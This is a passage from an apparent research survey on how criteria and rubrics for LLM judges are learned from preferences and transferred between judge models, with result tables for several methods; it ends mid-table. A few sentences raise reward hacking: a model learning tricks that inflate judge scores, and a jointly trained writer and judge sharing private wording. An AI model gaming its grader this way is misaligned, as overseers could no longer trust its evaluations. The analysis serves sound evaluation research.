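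The PPE gains of 6.6 and 4.0 points are more convincing because they rest on thousands of human votes, many on questions without a single right answer. But RRD uses more than the task here, adding answers from a second strong model and the prior assumption that GPT-4o is better than Llama3-8B. The paper warns that this assumption can fail where people prefer a cautious or brief answer.

When Sun and colleagues ran RRD on RubricBench, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 57.6%, which is 2.4 points above its score with no criteria and 1.4 points below its score with criteria it wrote itself from the prompt. RRD did better than the judge's own criteria on chat (65.3% against 54.7%) but worse on science and mathematics (56.8% against 64.4%) and on code (53.8% against 59.0%). The judge and benchmark both differ from the original, and Sun and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so this is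 not a strict replication. Still, a fix that works generally should have closed some of the gap to the 83.1% that the same judge scored with expert criteria. The annotators who wrote those criteria had not read the answers either, so the prompt alone can be enough for writing good criteria, at least for people who recognise its unstated requirements.

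## Do criteria learned from human preferences work for other judges?

A model that writes criteria from the prompt alone has to guess what people will care about. Human preferences can replace some of that guessing. Researchers have collected many pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one, and a model can read a marked pair and propose criteria that explain the choice. If those criteria also explain the choices in other pairs, a judge can apply them to answers that nobody has ranked. The criteria are most useful if they work for judges that had no part in finding them, since otherwise every new judge would need its own.

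### From preferences to a constitution

Constitutional AI, described earlier, starts from principles and uses them to produce preferences. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the procedure. They start from preferences and look for a short list of principles from which a model can reproduce them. Let *p*ₒ be the original preferences and *p*_M(*c*) the choices that model *M* makes on the same pairs when it follows constitution *c*. The goal is to find

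arg max over *c* of agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*,

where agreement is the share of identical choices and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed, usually five. The judge *M* is part of the formula, so the best constitution for one judge need not be the best for another.

Nobody can search through all possible constitutions, so the method approximates the best one in five steps:

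1. **Propose.** A model reads one pair with the human choice and suggests short rules that may explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produced rules of both kinds.
2. **Cluster.** A second model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups rules with similar numbers.
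3. **Deduplicate.** The method keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. **Filter.** The method discards rules that don't help to reproduce the human choices and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

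In one experiment, replacing testing and filtering with a random draw reduced the share of choices that GPT-4o's constitutions reproduced from 66.4% to 40.8%.

The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a collection of answer pairs that people have compared. It used 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 others to test them. GPT-4o agreed with the human choices 72.6% of the time without a constitution and 68.5% with one. The constitution added little because GPT-4o's training had already given it similar preferences, and five short rules are a crude summary of them. To test a case where a constitution could help, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o's agreement was then 26.9% without a constitution and 66.4% with one. The rules it had found included "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical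 logic".

### Giving the constitution to another model

The researchers also used the reversed labels for a first test on other judges. With GPT-4o's constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, improved only from 35.9% to 39.5%. The researchers then gave the constitution that had worked best on the training pairs to two of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Judge | No constitution | GPT-4o's constitution |
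|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

Both Claude models improved a great deal, though less than GPT-4o. This is limited evidence of transfer, because when all the labels are reversed, a judge can do well by picking the answer it considers worse. Reversing GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts gave 72.3% in the main experiment, more than its constitutions achieved. Reversing Claude 3 Opus's verdicts would give about 76%, compared with the 58.9% it reached with the constitution. The judges may therefore have taken little more from the rules than "choose the bad answer", and followed that imperfectly. The test also used only one constitution and 65 pairs.

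A better test would use preferences that differ from the judge's in content, not only in direction. Findeis and colleagues have such data from two groups of people born in different regions, but they used GPT-4o both to find the principles and to apply them. On 30 choices by the first group, GPT-4o agreed with 58.3% without principles, 77.2% with principles drawn from that group's choices and 50.0% with principles drawn from the second group's. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers found and tested the principles on the same pairs. They also included only pairs in which the first group preferred the model Mistral-7B, so a description of that model's concise style would explain many of the choices. Still, the comparison shows that learned criteria reflect the preferences of particular people and can reduce a judge's agreement with others.

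A follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), directly measured whether models understand such principles in the same way. Six models applied principles that each of them had found in three collections of human preferences. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favoured the same answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a single model compared with itself. About three quarters of the agreement above the 50% expected by chance therefore remained when the model changed. The principles transfer between models to some degree, but even a single model applies them inconsistently, partly because many are vague. Rewriting the weaker ones using examples on which they failed made the final verdicts depend less on how the votes were combined.

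Findeis and colleagues also warn that very different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well. Three of their six constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels favoured verbose or redundant answers. Annotators probably didn't mean to reward redundancy, but longer answers tended to win. A rule that only correlates with the preferences passes the same test as the real reason for them.

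### Checking each criterion against the labels

Later methods keep the idea but compare the two answers more closely. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model read a prompt with its ranked answers and write two kinds of criteria. *Hard rules* restate explicit demands of the prompt, such as a word limit, and *principles* describe less tangible qualities, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the new criteria, and the method keeps the criteria only if the verdict matches the original ranking. In *CDRRM* (2026), the model describes the chosen and rejected answers separately before it writes the criteria, which then go through a similar check.

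If the model would have picked the right answer without any criteria, almost any list of criteria will pass the check, including an irrelevant one. Passing therefore shows that the criteria are compatible with the preference, but not that they explain it. A stricter filter would keep only criteria that turn a wrong verdict into a right one, or that help a different model.

Some of the preferences come from models or programs instead of people. In OpenRubrics, two reward models (models trained to score answers) ranked the scientific and medical answers, and another part of the data got its labels from programs that check whether answers follow instructions. *EvoLM*, which a later section discusses, builds its preference pairs entirely from a model's own outputs, without human labels.

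Liu and colleagues used their criteria to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write criteria and one to judge with them. Together they averaged 70.1% on ten tests, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model doing both jobs. Since training changed both the writer and the judge, the result doesn't show whether the criteria would help an outside judge. One of their baselines comes closer to testing this, although its criteria don't come from preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% on its own and 71.3% with criteria from GPT-4.1-mini. Most of this gain comes from two subsets of the benchmark RewardBench 2, which test following precise instructions and staying on topic. On the other eight tests the average gain is 2.3 points, and on ordinary chat the criteria lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

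### One rubric from 70 pairs

Liu and colleagues' method and *CDRRM* need thousands of preference pairs because they train a model on the results. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, which produces a single general rubric from very few pairs without training a model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, discussed in the previous section, adapts this method to images.

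Auto-Rubric works through the pairs in batches of ten. As in the image version, the model that writes the criteria explains each human choice and revises its criteria if they lead to the wrong verdict. Here that model is Qwen3-32B, and it can revise the criteria up to ten times for each pair. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the share of pairs with a correct verdict rose from 86.1% to 95.8% during these revisions.

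The next step reduces the pile of criteria to a core set that covers many subjects without repetition. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. If the matrix *E* contains the vectors of a set *R* of criteria, the *coding rate* of the set is

*C* = ½ log det( *I* + *E*ᵀ*E* / (*ε*²|*R*|) ),

where *I* is the identity matrix, |*R*| is the number of criteria and *ε* is a tolerance, here 0.5. The value is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions. For example, a single criterion with a vector of length 1 has a rate of ½ log 5 ≈ 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, but adding a criterion whose vector is at a right angle to the first raises it to ½ log 9 ≈ 1.10. The method repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when new batches contribute almost nothing.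 On HelpSteer3 this happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria left. A model then organised them under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to the context.

Several judges then used the same rubric on four benchmarks. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent. For comparison, it includes human-written judging instructions adapted from the Arena-Hard benchmark and constitutions from the method of Findeis and colleagues.

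| Judge | No criteria | Arena-Hard instructions | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

All six judges improved, by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the criteria, gained 3.8 points, while GPT-4o and Claude, which come from other companies, gained 4.0 and 2.5. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker judge, improved by 1.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the benchmark. Five repetitions with different samples of 70 pairs gave nearly the same results, so the gains did not depend on a lucky sample. This is good evidence that a learned rubric can help judges that had no part in writing it, though only by a few points.

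Xie and colleagues also come close to the grid of authors and judges described in the first section. Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a rubric and judged with all three, and every rubric improved every judge. Claude was the best judge, but on RewardBench 2 its rubric helped the other judges less than Qwen's did. The comparison slightly favours Qwen, because the researchers used it to choose which model would write their rubrics and then reported their main results on the same benchmarks.

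It is less clear that human preferences cause the gains. When the researchers replaced them with pairs that GPT-4 had scored, average accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points for the three judges they compared in detail. Checking the criteria against the labels also accounts for only part of the improvement. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% with no criteria, 79.8% with criteria written in one attempt and never checked, and 82.3% with the full procedure, so the unchecked criteria produced almost two thirds of the gain. Much of that may come from a general reminder to consider accuracy, instructions and clarity. The smaller gains from the Arena-Hard instructions fit this explanation, but only a control with irrelevant criteria could measure the effect.

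### A bank of criteria with learned weights

The largest reported gains from preference data come from Support Vector Rubrics, which Sun and colleagues proposed in the paper cited earlier for its baselines. Unlike Auto-Rubric, which uses the same rubric for every prompt, this method selects a few criteria for each prompt from a bank of about a thousand and learns how much each should count. It is named after the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by concentrating on the examples closest to the boundary between them.

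To build the bank, GPT-OSS-120B reads pairs of answers from HelpSteer3 with the human choice and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. A program removes near-duplicates. For each criterion *i*, the judge decides whether each of two answers, *a* and *b*, passes and which is better on that criterion. The pass decisions contribute +1 to a score *zᵢ* if only *a* passes, −1 if only *b* passes, and 0 otherwise. The preference between the answers adds or subtracts 0.25, so *zᵢ* runs from −1.25 to +1.25.

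The *margin* combines the numbers:

*F*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ *αᵢ*(*x*) · *wᵢ* · *zᵢ*(*x*, *a*, *b*).

Here *x* is the prompt, and *αᵢ*(*x*) comes from a *selector*, a small neural network that takes the words of the prompt as input and outputs exactly zero for most criteria. The weight *wᵢ* is how much a criterion counts in general, and it is the same for every prompt. Answer *a* wins if *F* is positive, and answer *b* wins if *F* is negative.

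The landlord's notice from the first section illustrates this, using invented values. Answer A gives the right day but exceeds the word limit, while answer B gives the wrong day, keeps to the limit and apologises.

| Criterion | Selector *α* | Weight *w* | Verdict *z* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the facts in the request | 0.6 | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.500 |
| Keeps to the length limit | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.25 | −0.375 |
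| Has a considerate tone | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.013 |

The margin is about 1.11, so A wins. If all three criteria counted equally, the verdicts would sum to 1.25 − 1.25 − 0.25 = −0.25, and B would win even though it has the wrong day.

Training adjusts the selector and the weights so that *F*, the margin in favour of the preferred answer, is positive. The main penalty for each pair is log(1 + *e*^(−*F*)), which is close to zero when *F* is large and grows as *F* becomes negative. A second penalty discourages the selector from choosing near-duplicates.

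After each round of training, the method collects hard pairs, which have a margin of 0.2 or less. In the example, if the first criterion still had a weight of 0.6, A would win by only about 0.06 and the pair would count as hard. For each hard pair, GPT-OSS-120B also writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The method picks the inferior answer that comes closest to winning and prompts for further criteria that would show it is worse. It then removes criteria that are rarely useful or repeat others. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on about 36,600 pairs. The bank stayed at about 1,000 criteria, but the number in active use rose from 19 to 86.

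### The same bank with five judges

Sun and colleagues then kept the bank, selector and weights fixed and replaced the judge. Four of the five judges in the table were not used in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent on RubricBench, the benchmark of misleading pairs from the previous section.

| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Learned bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (used in training) | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
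| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | 80.6 |

The four new judges scored 19 to 24 points higher with the borrowed criteria than with none, almost as large a gain as that of the judge used in training (28). They also scored 16 to 29 points higher with the borrowed criteria than with their own. With 1,147 pairs, gains of this size can't be due to chance. The judges' own criteria helped two judges and harmed three.

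GPT-4o-mini's result stands out because Zhang and colleagues measured 73.4% for it with expert criteria, seven points less than with the bank. But in their experiment the judge combined the criteria itself, whereas with the bank it only assesses each criterion and the formula combines the assessments. The prompt also matters, since without criteria GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in their experiment and 56.1% here, where the prompt tells it to ignore length and position.

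### How much of the gain is in the wording?

The new judges received more than a list of criteria, because the selector had already chosen the relevant ones and the weights determined how to handle conflicts between them. Sun and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge.

| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8% |
| New criteria describe a good answer instead of contrasting two | 73.5% |
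| No search for hard pairs | 77.6% |
| No newly written inferior answers | 79.0% |
| Judge grades each answer separately | 79.7% |
| Selected criteria all count equally | 64.3% |

Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the score by far the most, by 18.5 points. The judge still had six criteria from the learned bank, chosen by the learned selector, but scored only 5.3 points more than with its own criteria. Copying only the text of the selected criteria into another judge's prompt would therefore probably lose most of the benefit. The wording also matters, since more generic criteria lowered the score by 9.3 points even with learned weights. The effects of weights and wording overlap, so the two losses can't be added together.

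Using only the top criterion for each prompt gave 81.5% accuracy, almost the same as using all six, which helps to explain the role of the weights. The top criterion must normally outweigh the other five combined, but under equal weights those five can outweigh it. The method therefore learns from preferences mainly which single question to ask about a given kind of prompt. Wei and colleagues found something similar for Llama-3.2-1B, where learned weights fixed a failing judge without any change to the questions.

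Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.4% on code and from 60.8% to 82.4% on science and mathematics, which is surprising because the selector rarely chose criteria about those subjects. The bank contains 159 criteria about code and 27 about science and mathematics, but on the whole benchmark the selector chose the code criteria only 32 times and the science and mathematics criteria twice. Almost two thirds of its selections were general criteria or ones about safety, such as whether a refusal is clear. The reported selections add up to about 40 per pair, although the method uses six, so the counts may include more than the final choices.

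Criteria that scarcely mention code can't have taught the judge to program, but they may have directed it to a general fault that many of the rejected answers share, such as adding things the user didn't ask for. Sun and colleagues' suggestion that one decisive criterion often settles a difficult pair is compatible with this. Shuffling the selector's choices between prompts, as a control, would show whether the match between criterion and prompt matters.

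The training and test data may also be related. Sun and colleagues removed 4.9% of the training examples because they shared long word sequences with the benchmarks. This was the right precaution, but the overlap suggests that some of the material comes from common sources. Removing identical passages doesn't remove similar prompts or similar habits among the labellers.

### The gain disappears on ordinary pairs

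Sun and colleagues also tested the bank on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three widely used benchmarks whose pairs were not selected in the same way for misleading judges. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without criteria and 87.2% with the bank. With criteria it wrote itself, its average fell to 78.5%, with some of the largest losses on chat. A judge that is usually right can evidently become much less accurate by following criteria it has just written, and the learned bank at least avoids this harm.

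The average difference is small because larger gains and losses on individual tests partly cancel out. The bank raised accuracy on precise instruction-following from 67.5% to 81.9%, but lowered it on the two safety tests, from 91.4% to 82.8% and from 83.3% to 72.4%. Without the instruction-following test, the bank's average would be about one point below the plain judge's.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, shows the opposite pattern to the bank, scoring 90.3% on these benchmarks but only 61.0% on RubricBench. The bank therefore seems most useful for pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Judges do struggle with such pairs, and someone who worries about models learning to impress their graders might value the correction highly. But the 23-point average gain is little evidence of how much the bank helps on ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues tested those only with the judge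 used in training, so we don't know whether the other four judges would gain or lose on them.

### Similar accuracy, different decisions

On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scores 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with expert criteria, but the two sets of criteria lead it to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. Only the bank led to the right answer on 152 pairs, and only the expert criteria did on 155. Both led to the right answer on 798 pairs and to the wrong one on 42. Despite the similar scores, these verdicts don't support the conclusion that the bank has recovered what the experts knew.

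If the errors were completely unrelated, we would expect disagreement on

0.828 × 0.169 + 0.172 × 0.831 ≈ 28.3%

of the pairs, so the actual figure is close to what chance would produce. Two sets of criteria with the same content should fail on many of the same pairs, especially with the same judge. These fail almost independently. A method that could tell which set to trust on each pair would be right up to 96% of the time, which makes combining them more promising than replacing one with the other.

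Sun and colleagues read the pairs on which the bank and the expert criteria disagreed. The bank did better where the expert criteria were too specific or rewarded completeness too much. One user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The expert criteria favoured a long reply that covered unrequested topics, and the bank favoured the short one. For a piece of fiction, the expert verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast item.

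The expert criteria did better where the judge had to notice what the user was asking for. When one user wanted help polishing a personal introduction, the bank led the judge to prefer a tidy list of suggestions to the revised text, because it had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task. When another user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, the bank led the judge to prefer a confident calculation to a question about what the numbers meant. Of the bank's 159 criteria about code, 118 concern formatting, so a neatly presented program that doesn't work can beat a plainer one that does. Sun and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which preferences between programs often depended on presentation. They also trace the bank's weakness on safety to the data, since HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which the better answer is a refusal.

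## Can a model trained to write criteria serve judges it was not trained with?

The bank of criteria that Sun and colleagues moved from judge to judge is limited to the criteria already in it, whereas a model trained to write criteria produces new ones for each prompt. The model's skill could help any judge, but part of that skill might be specific to the one judge used in its training.

### How researchers train an author

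*EvoLM* uses a simple version of the training loop. Qwen3-8B writes the criteria, and Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model of the same family, uses them to judge. Training never changes the judge.

1. The author reads a prompt, but no answers, and writes several alternative rubrics with weights.
2. The judge uses each rubric to score two answers from 0 to 1. One of them, *a*⁺, counts as the better answer and the other, *a*⁻, as the worse.
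3. Each rubric *r* earns a reward, which is higher the further it puts *a*⁺ ahead of *a*⁻.
4. Training makes the author more likely to write rubrics like those with above-average rewards.

The reward is

*R*(*r*) = 0.7 · [*J*(*r*, *a*⁺) − *J*(*r*, *a*⁻)] + 0.3 · *F*(*r*),

where *J* is the judge's score and *F* is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. In the example of the landlord's notice, the weighted checklist gave 0.80 to the notice with the right day and 0.40 to the one with the wrong day. It would earn 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 = 0.58. With equal weights the scores were 0.50 and 0.75, so the same questions would earn only 0.125.

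The loop needs a way to decide which of two answers is better, and EvoLM does this without labels. The same Qwen3-8B also learns to answer prompts, with the judge's scores as its reward, and the two kinds of training alternate every 50 steps. EvoLM treats the model's current answer as better than one it gave 20 to 100 steps earlier. This is somewhat circular. If the model learns a trick that raises the judge's scores, its later answers will contain more of that trick, and the model will then be rewarded for writing criteria that favour it. Only tests with outside labels can show whether this has happened.

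Other systems start from labelled preferences. Rubric-ARM, presented by Xu, Liu and colleagues in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), uses the preference data that Liu and colleagues collected for OpenRubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) takes its answer pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset and rewards the model that writes the criteria only if the preferred answer scores strictly higher. The paper points out that telling two given answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. For example, if the worse notices in the training data happened to lack an apology, a criterion about apologies would earn the full reward.

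Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, use preferences from UltraFeedback, where the labels come from an AI model. For each pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics and also acts as the judge. They calculate

*m*(*r*) = log *p*(right answer | *r*) − log *p*(wrong answer | *r*),

which is positive when the judge favours the right answer. A rubric is helpful if *m*(*r*) is positive and higher than the value without a rubric, and misleading if it is negative and lower than that value. The author then learns to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one. Unlike the authors in EvoLM and Rubric-ARM, this one reads both answers before it writes, so it can hint at the verdict.

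### The same author with three new judges

The EvoLM researchers paired the trained author with three judges that had not been used in its training. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in per cent, first with criteria from the untrained Qwen3-8B and then with criteria from the trained author.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench 2, average** | 26.2 → 46.0 | 39.7 → 62.4 | 40.5 → 43.9 | 30.1 → 28.7 |
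| Factuality | 27.8 → 37.2 | 37.4 → 49.9 | 36.2 → 37.9 | 27.8 → 29.4 |
| Precise instructions | 26.5 → 30.6 | 33.6 → 41.7 | 24.7 → 26.4 | 22.9 → 25.4 |
| Mathematics | 38.1 → 54.0 | 51.5 → 74.3 | 57.7 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 28.5 |
| Safety | 25.0 → 43.5 | 49.9 → 55.3 | 48.7 → 48.0 | 38.5 → 31.9 |
| Staying on topic | 30.2 → 54.4 | 45.5 → 71.0 | 43.2 → 39.9 | 28.5 → 35.0 |
| Ties | 9.7 → 56.1 | 20.3 → 82.2 | 32.5 → 57.6 | 34.2 → 22.1 |
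| **JudgeBench, overall** | 36.0 → 43.4 | 46.6 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 39.1 | 24.6 → 35.7 |
| Knowledge | 34.4 → 45.5 | 48.1 → 57.1 | 40.9 → 42.9 | 31.2 → 36.4 |
| Reasoning | 38.8 → 39.8 | 33.7 → 68.4 | 32.7 → 31.6 | 17.3 → 34.7 |
| Mathematics | 30.4 → 30.4 | 53.6 → 66.1 | 37.5 → 26.8 | 28.6 → 33.9 |
| Coding | 42.9 → 61.9 | 61.9 → 61.9 | 40.5 → 59.5 | 11.9 → 38.1 |

Qwen3-8B gained more than the judge used in training. The results for OLMo and Mistral are much weaker. The averages on RewardBench 2 depend heavily on the "Ties" subset, which contains questions with several equally good answers. Without that subset, the average rises by 14.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 14.9 for Qwen3-8B, but it rises by only 0.8 for Mistral and falls by 0.9 for OLMo. On this benchmark, the benefit hardly extends beyond the Qwen family.

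Mistral gained 11 points on JudgeBench but reached only 35.7%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The most likely reason for such low scores is that the judge often gives both answers the same score, which the test counts as an error. (*Rubrics on Trial* gives half credit for ties.) Some of the gains may therefore come from fewer ties rather than better verdicts. OLMo's gain of 1.1 points is four pairs out of 350.

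The table also has no condition without criteria. For Qwen3-8B, it shows only a gain over criteria that the same model wrote before training. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara measured 69.7% for Qwen3-8B without criteria on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties subset. On the same five subsets, the judge in EvoLM averages 43.6% with criteria written before training and 58.4% with criteria written after it. The procedures differ, since the judge in EvoLM grades each answer alone and the one in *C2* compares the answers. Still, someone who can let Qwen3-8B compare the answers may not need either set of criteria.

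### What the author learned to write

One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five criteria of equal weight, such as whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area". The trained model put 80% of the weight on a single criterion, that the area is 144. Over 100 prompts, the share of criteria that name a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3% after training, and the share that are only short labels, such as "Flow and Coherence", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

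The prompt also contributed to this change. It includes an instruction to write a "dealbreaker" criterion that states the expected answer, if there is one, with a suggested weight such as 0.8. In the examples, the untrained model's lists of five or six criteria look more like they came from an earlier prompt without that instruction. If the untrained model also used the earlier prompt in the accuracy comparison, some of the gain comes from the change in prompt.

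OLMo's accuracy in mathematics fell on both benchmarks, even though criteria that contain the answer work like an answer key (see the first section) and should help any judge that can look for a number. The model that wrote the criteria may have supplied some wrong answers, but the two Qwen judges would have received those too. OLMo may also be worse at multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results, which the judge has to do itself.

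### Does a small judge make a better teacher?

The EvoLM researchers also repeated the training with judges of six sizes. The two accuracies in the table are for each judge using criteria written by the model trained alongside it. The last column is the final answering model's average score on twelve tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

| Judge used in training | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Final model |
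|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.1 | 34.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 43.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.6 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Larger judges were generally more accurate, but training with the 1.7B judge produced the best final model. The researchers suggest that a larger judge can work with vague criteria, so the model writing the criteria gains less from making them precise. A small judge can separate the answers only if the criteria state exactly what to look for.

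But the pattern in the last column is weak. The 14B judge produced a final model only 0.3 points behind, and the scores go up and down with size instead of falling steadily. Two coding tests account for about 2 of the 2.8 points between the 1.7B and 4B judges. The paper reports only one run per size, so we don't know how much of this variation is chance.

Combining this experiment with the previous one gives a better test of the explanation. Judging with criteria from the writer trained with the 1.7B judge, Qwen3-8B scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 59.5% using criteria from the writer trained with Qwen3-8B itself. Without the Ties subset, the scores are almost equal (58.4% and 58.1%), and on JudgeBench they are 62.3% and 58.0%. A criteria writer trained with a small judge can therefore serve a larger judge of the same family at least as well as a writer trained with the larger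 judge.

This doesn't yet show that precision is the reason. The judge both rewards the author's criteria and scores the model's answers, and the experiment changes the judge in both roles at once. A proper test would use a small judge in one role and a large judge in the other, in both combinations, with several runs of each. It would also count the specific criteria each author writes. If precision is the reason, authors trained with small judges should write more of them, and their criteria should produce better final models even when a large judge scores the answers.

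### Training on agreement between rubrics

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) trains a model to write rubrics without needing to know which answer is better. The model writes eight rubrics for the same prompt, and a fixed model writes one answer to satisfy each rubric. A judge then scores every answer with every rubric. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well under the other rubrics, on the assumption that a complete rubric leads to an answer that satisfies most reasonable requirements. Smaller rewards encourage criteria that distinguish between the answers and don't duplicate each other. If all eight rubrics omit the same requirement, the reward doesn't penalize the omission.

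To test models trained to write criteria, Chen and colleagues took 700 prompts about health, finance, law and research, with answers from eight models. A judge ranked the answers twice, once with expert criteria and once with a trained model's criteria. With Qwen3.5-27B as judge, the two rankings agreed on 60.9% of pairs when the trained 8B model wrote the criteria, compared with 40.3% for the model it started from. With GLM-5.2 as judge, the figures were 60.1% and 37.4%. The trained models of the other two sizes also scored higher than their starting models with both judges.

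So the improvement doesn't depend on a particular test judge. But the paper doesn't name the judge used in training, so we can't tell whether the author was trained with either test judge. The second test also left out the competing models, including GPT-5.2, which came close to the 8B author with the first judge (58.0%). The same judge applies both the author's criteria and the expert ones, so misreading a requirement can distort both rankings in the same way.

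The test also does not show which part of the training transfers to other judges, because Chen and colleagues changed the judge only for the starting model and the fully trained one. Before the agreement stage, the rubric-writing model had learned to imitate about 207,000 existing rubrics. For the 8B model, this imitation raised the rank correlation with the expert ranking from 0.17 to 0.32, and the agreement stage raised it to 0.45.

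### Training the author and judge together

EvoLM trains the model that writes the criteria (the writer) with a fixed judge. Rubric-ARM trains both, starting from two copies of Qwen3-8B. The judge first learns to reach the labelled verdict using the writer's current criteria, then the writer learns to write criteria that lead this judge to that verdict, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues train the judge first because an unreliable judge would make the writer's reward noisy. Reversing the order lowered the average over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%, but about three quarters of that loss came from one test of precise instruction-following.

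If the two models are trained together, a phrase such as "balanced analysis" could come to mean whatever helps this judge match the labels. Accuracy would rise, but another judge would interpret the phrase differently. The model that writes the criteria sees only the prompt, so it can't signal which of the two answers won, but it could still learn which wording triggers useful behavior in that judge.

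The available results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. An earlier system by Liu and colleagues trained its criteria writer and judge separately. When each system uses its own judge, the jointly trained system scores 74.8% and the earlier one 70.1%. The order reversed when Chen and colleagues gave both writers' criteria to Qwen3.5-27B. With the jointly trained writer's criteria, it matched the expert ranking on 31.3% of pairs, compared with 35.3% for the separately trained writer's and 40.0% for those of the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to write criteria.

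Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The first is that Chen and colleagues count a tie as an error whenever the expert criteria separate the answers, and Rubric-ARM writes short rubrics, which produce more ties. Its top-ranked answer was also the experts' top answer for only 3.7% of prompts, whereas a random pick from the eight answers would match at least 12.5% of the time. We would expect this if several answers often tied for first place, because the measure gives credit only when all of them are top answers for the experts. On rank correlation, which penalizes ties less, Rubric-ARM is slightly ahead of the ordinary Qwen3-8B (0.24 against 0.21). The second explanation is that Rubric-ARM's own judge reads two answers side by side and picks one, so the model that writes the rubrics never had to learn to produce distinct scores.

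The subject matter also changed, from general requests to professional questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that models trained to write criteria do well on difficult chat but worse than plain prompting on average across nine test sets, with the worst results in mathematics and safety. It concludes that their skill is tied to the domains in which they trained. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the original ten tests with the pairs swapped, giving the jointly trained writer's criteria to the separately trained judge and vice versa. If the jointly trained writer and judge had developed an understanding that only they share, performance would fall in both swaps, with the tasks and scoring unchanged.

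The closest existing experiment is in *C2*. In addition to a model that writes rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara train a judge that labels each rubric helpful or misleading and ignores the misleading ones. They compare it with an ordinary judge trained to pick the better answer without rubrics. The figures are average accuracies in per cent on three benchmarks, for systems built from two different models.

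| Criteria | Qwen3-8B, ordinary judge | Qwen3-8B, vetting judge | Tulu3-8B, ordinary judge | Tulu3-8B, vetting judge |
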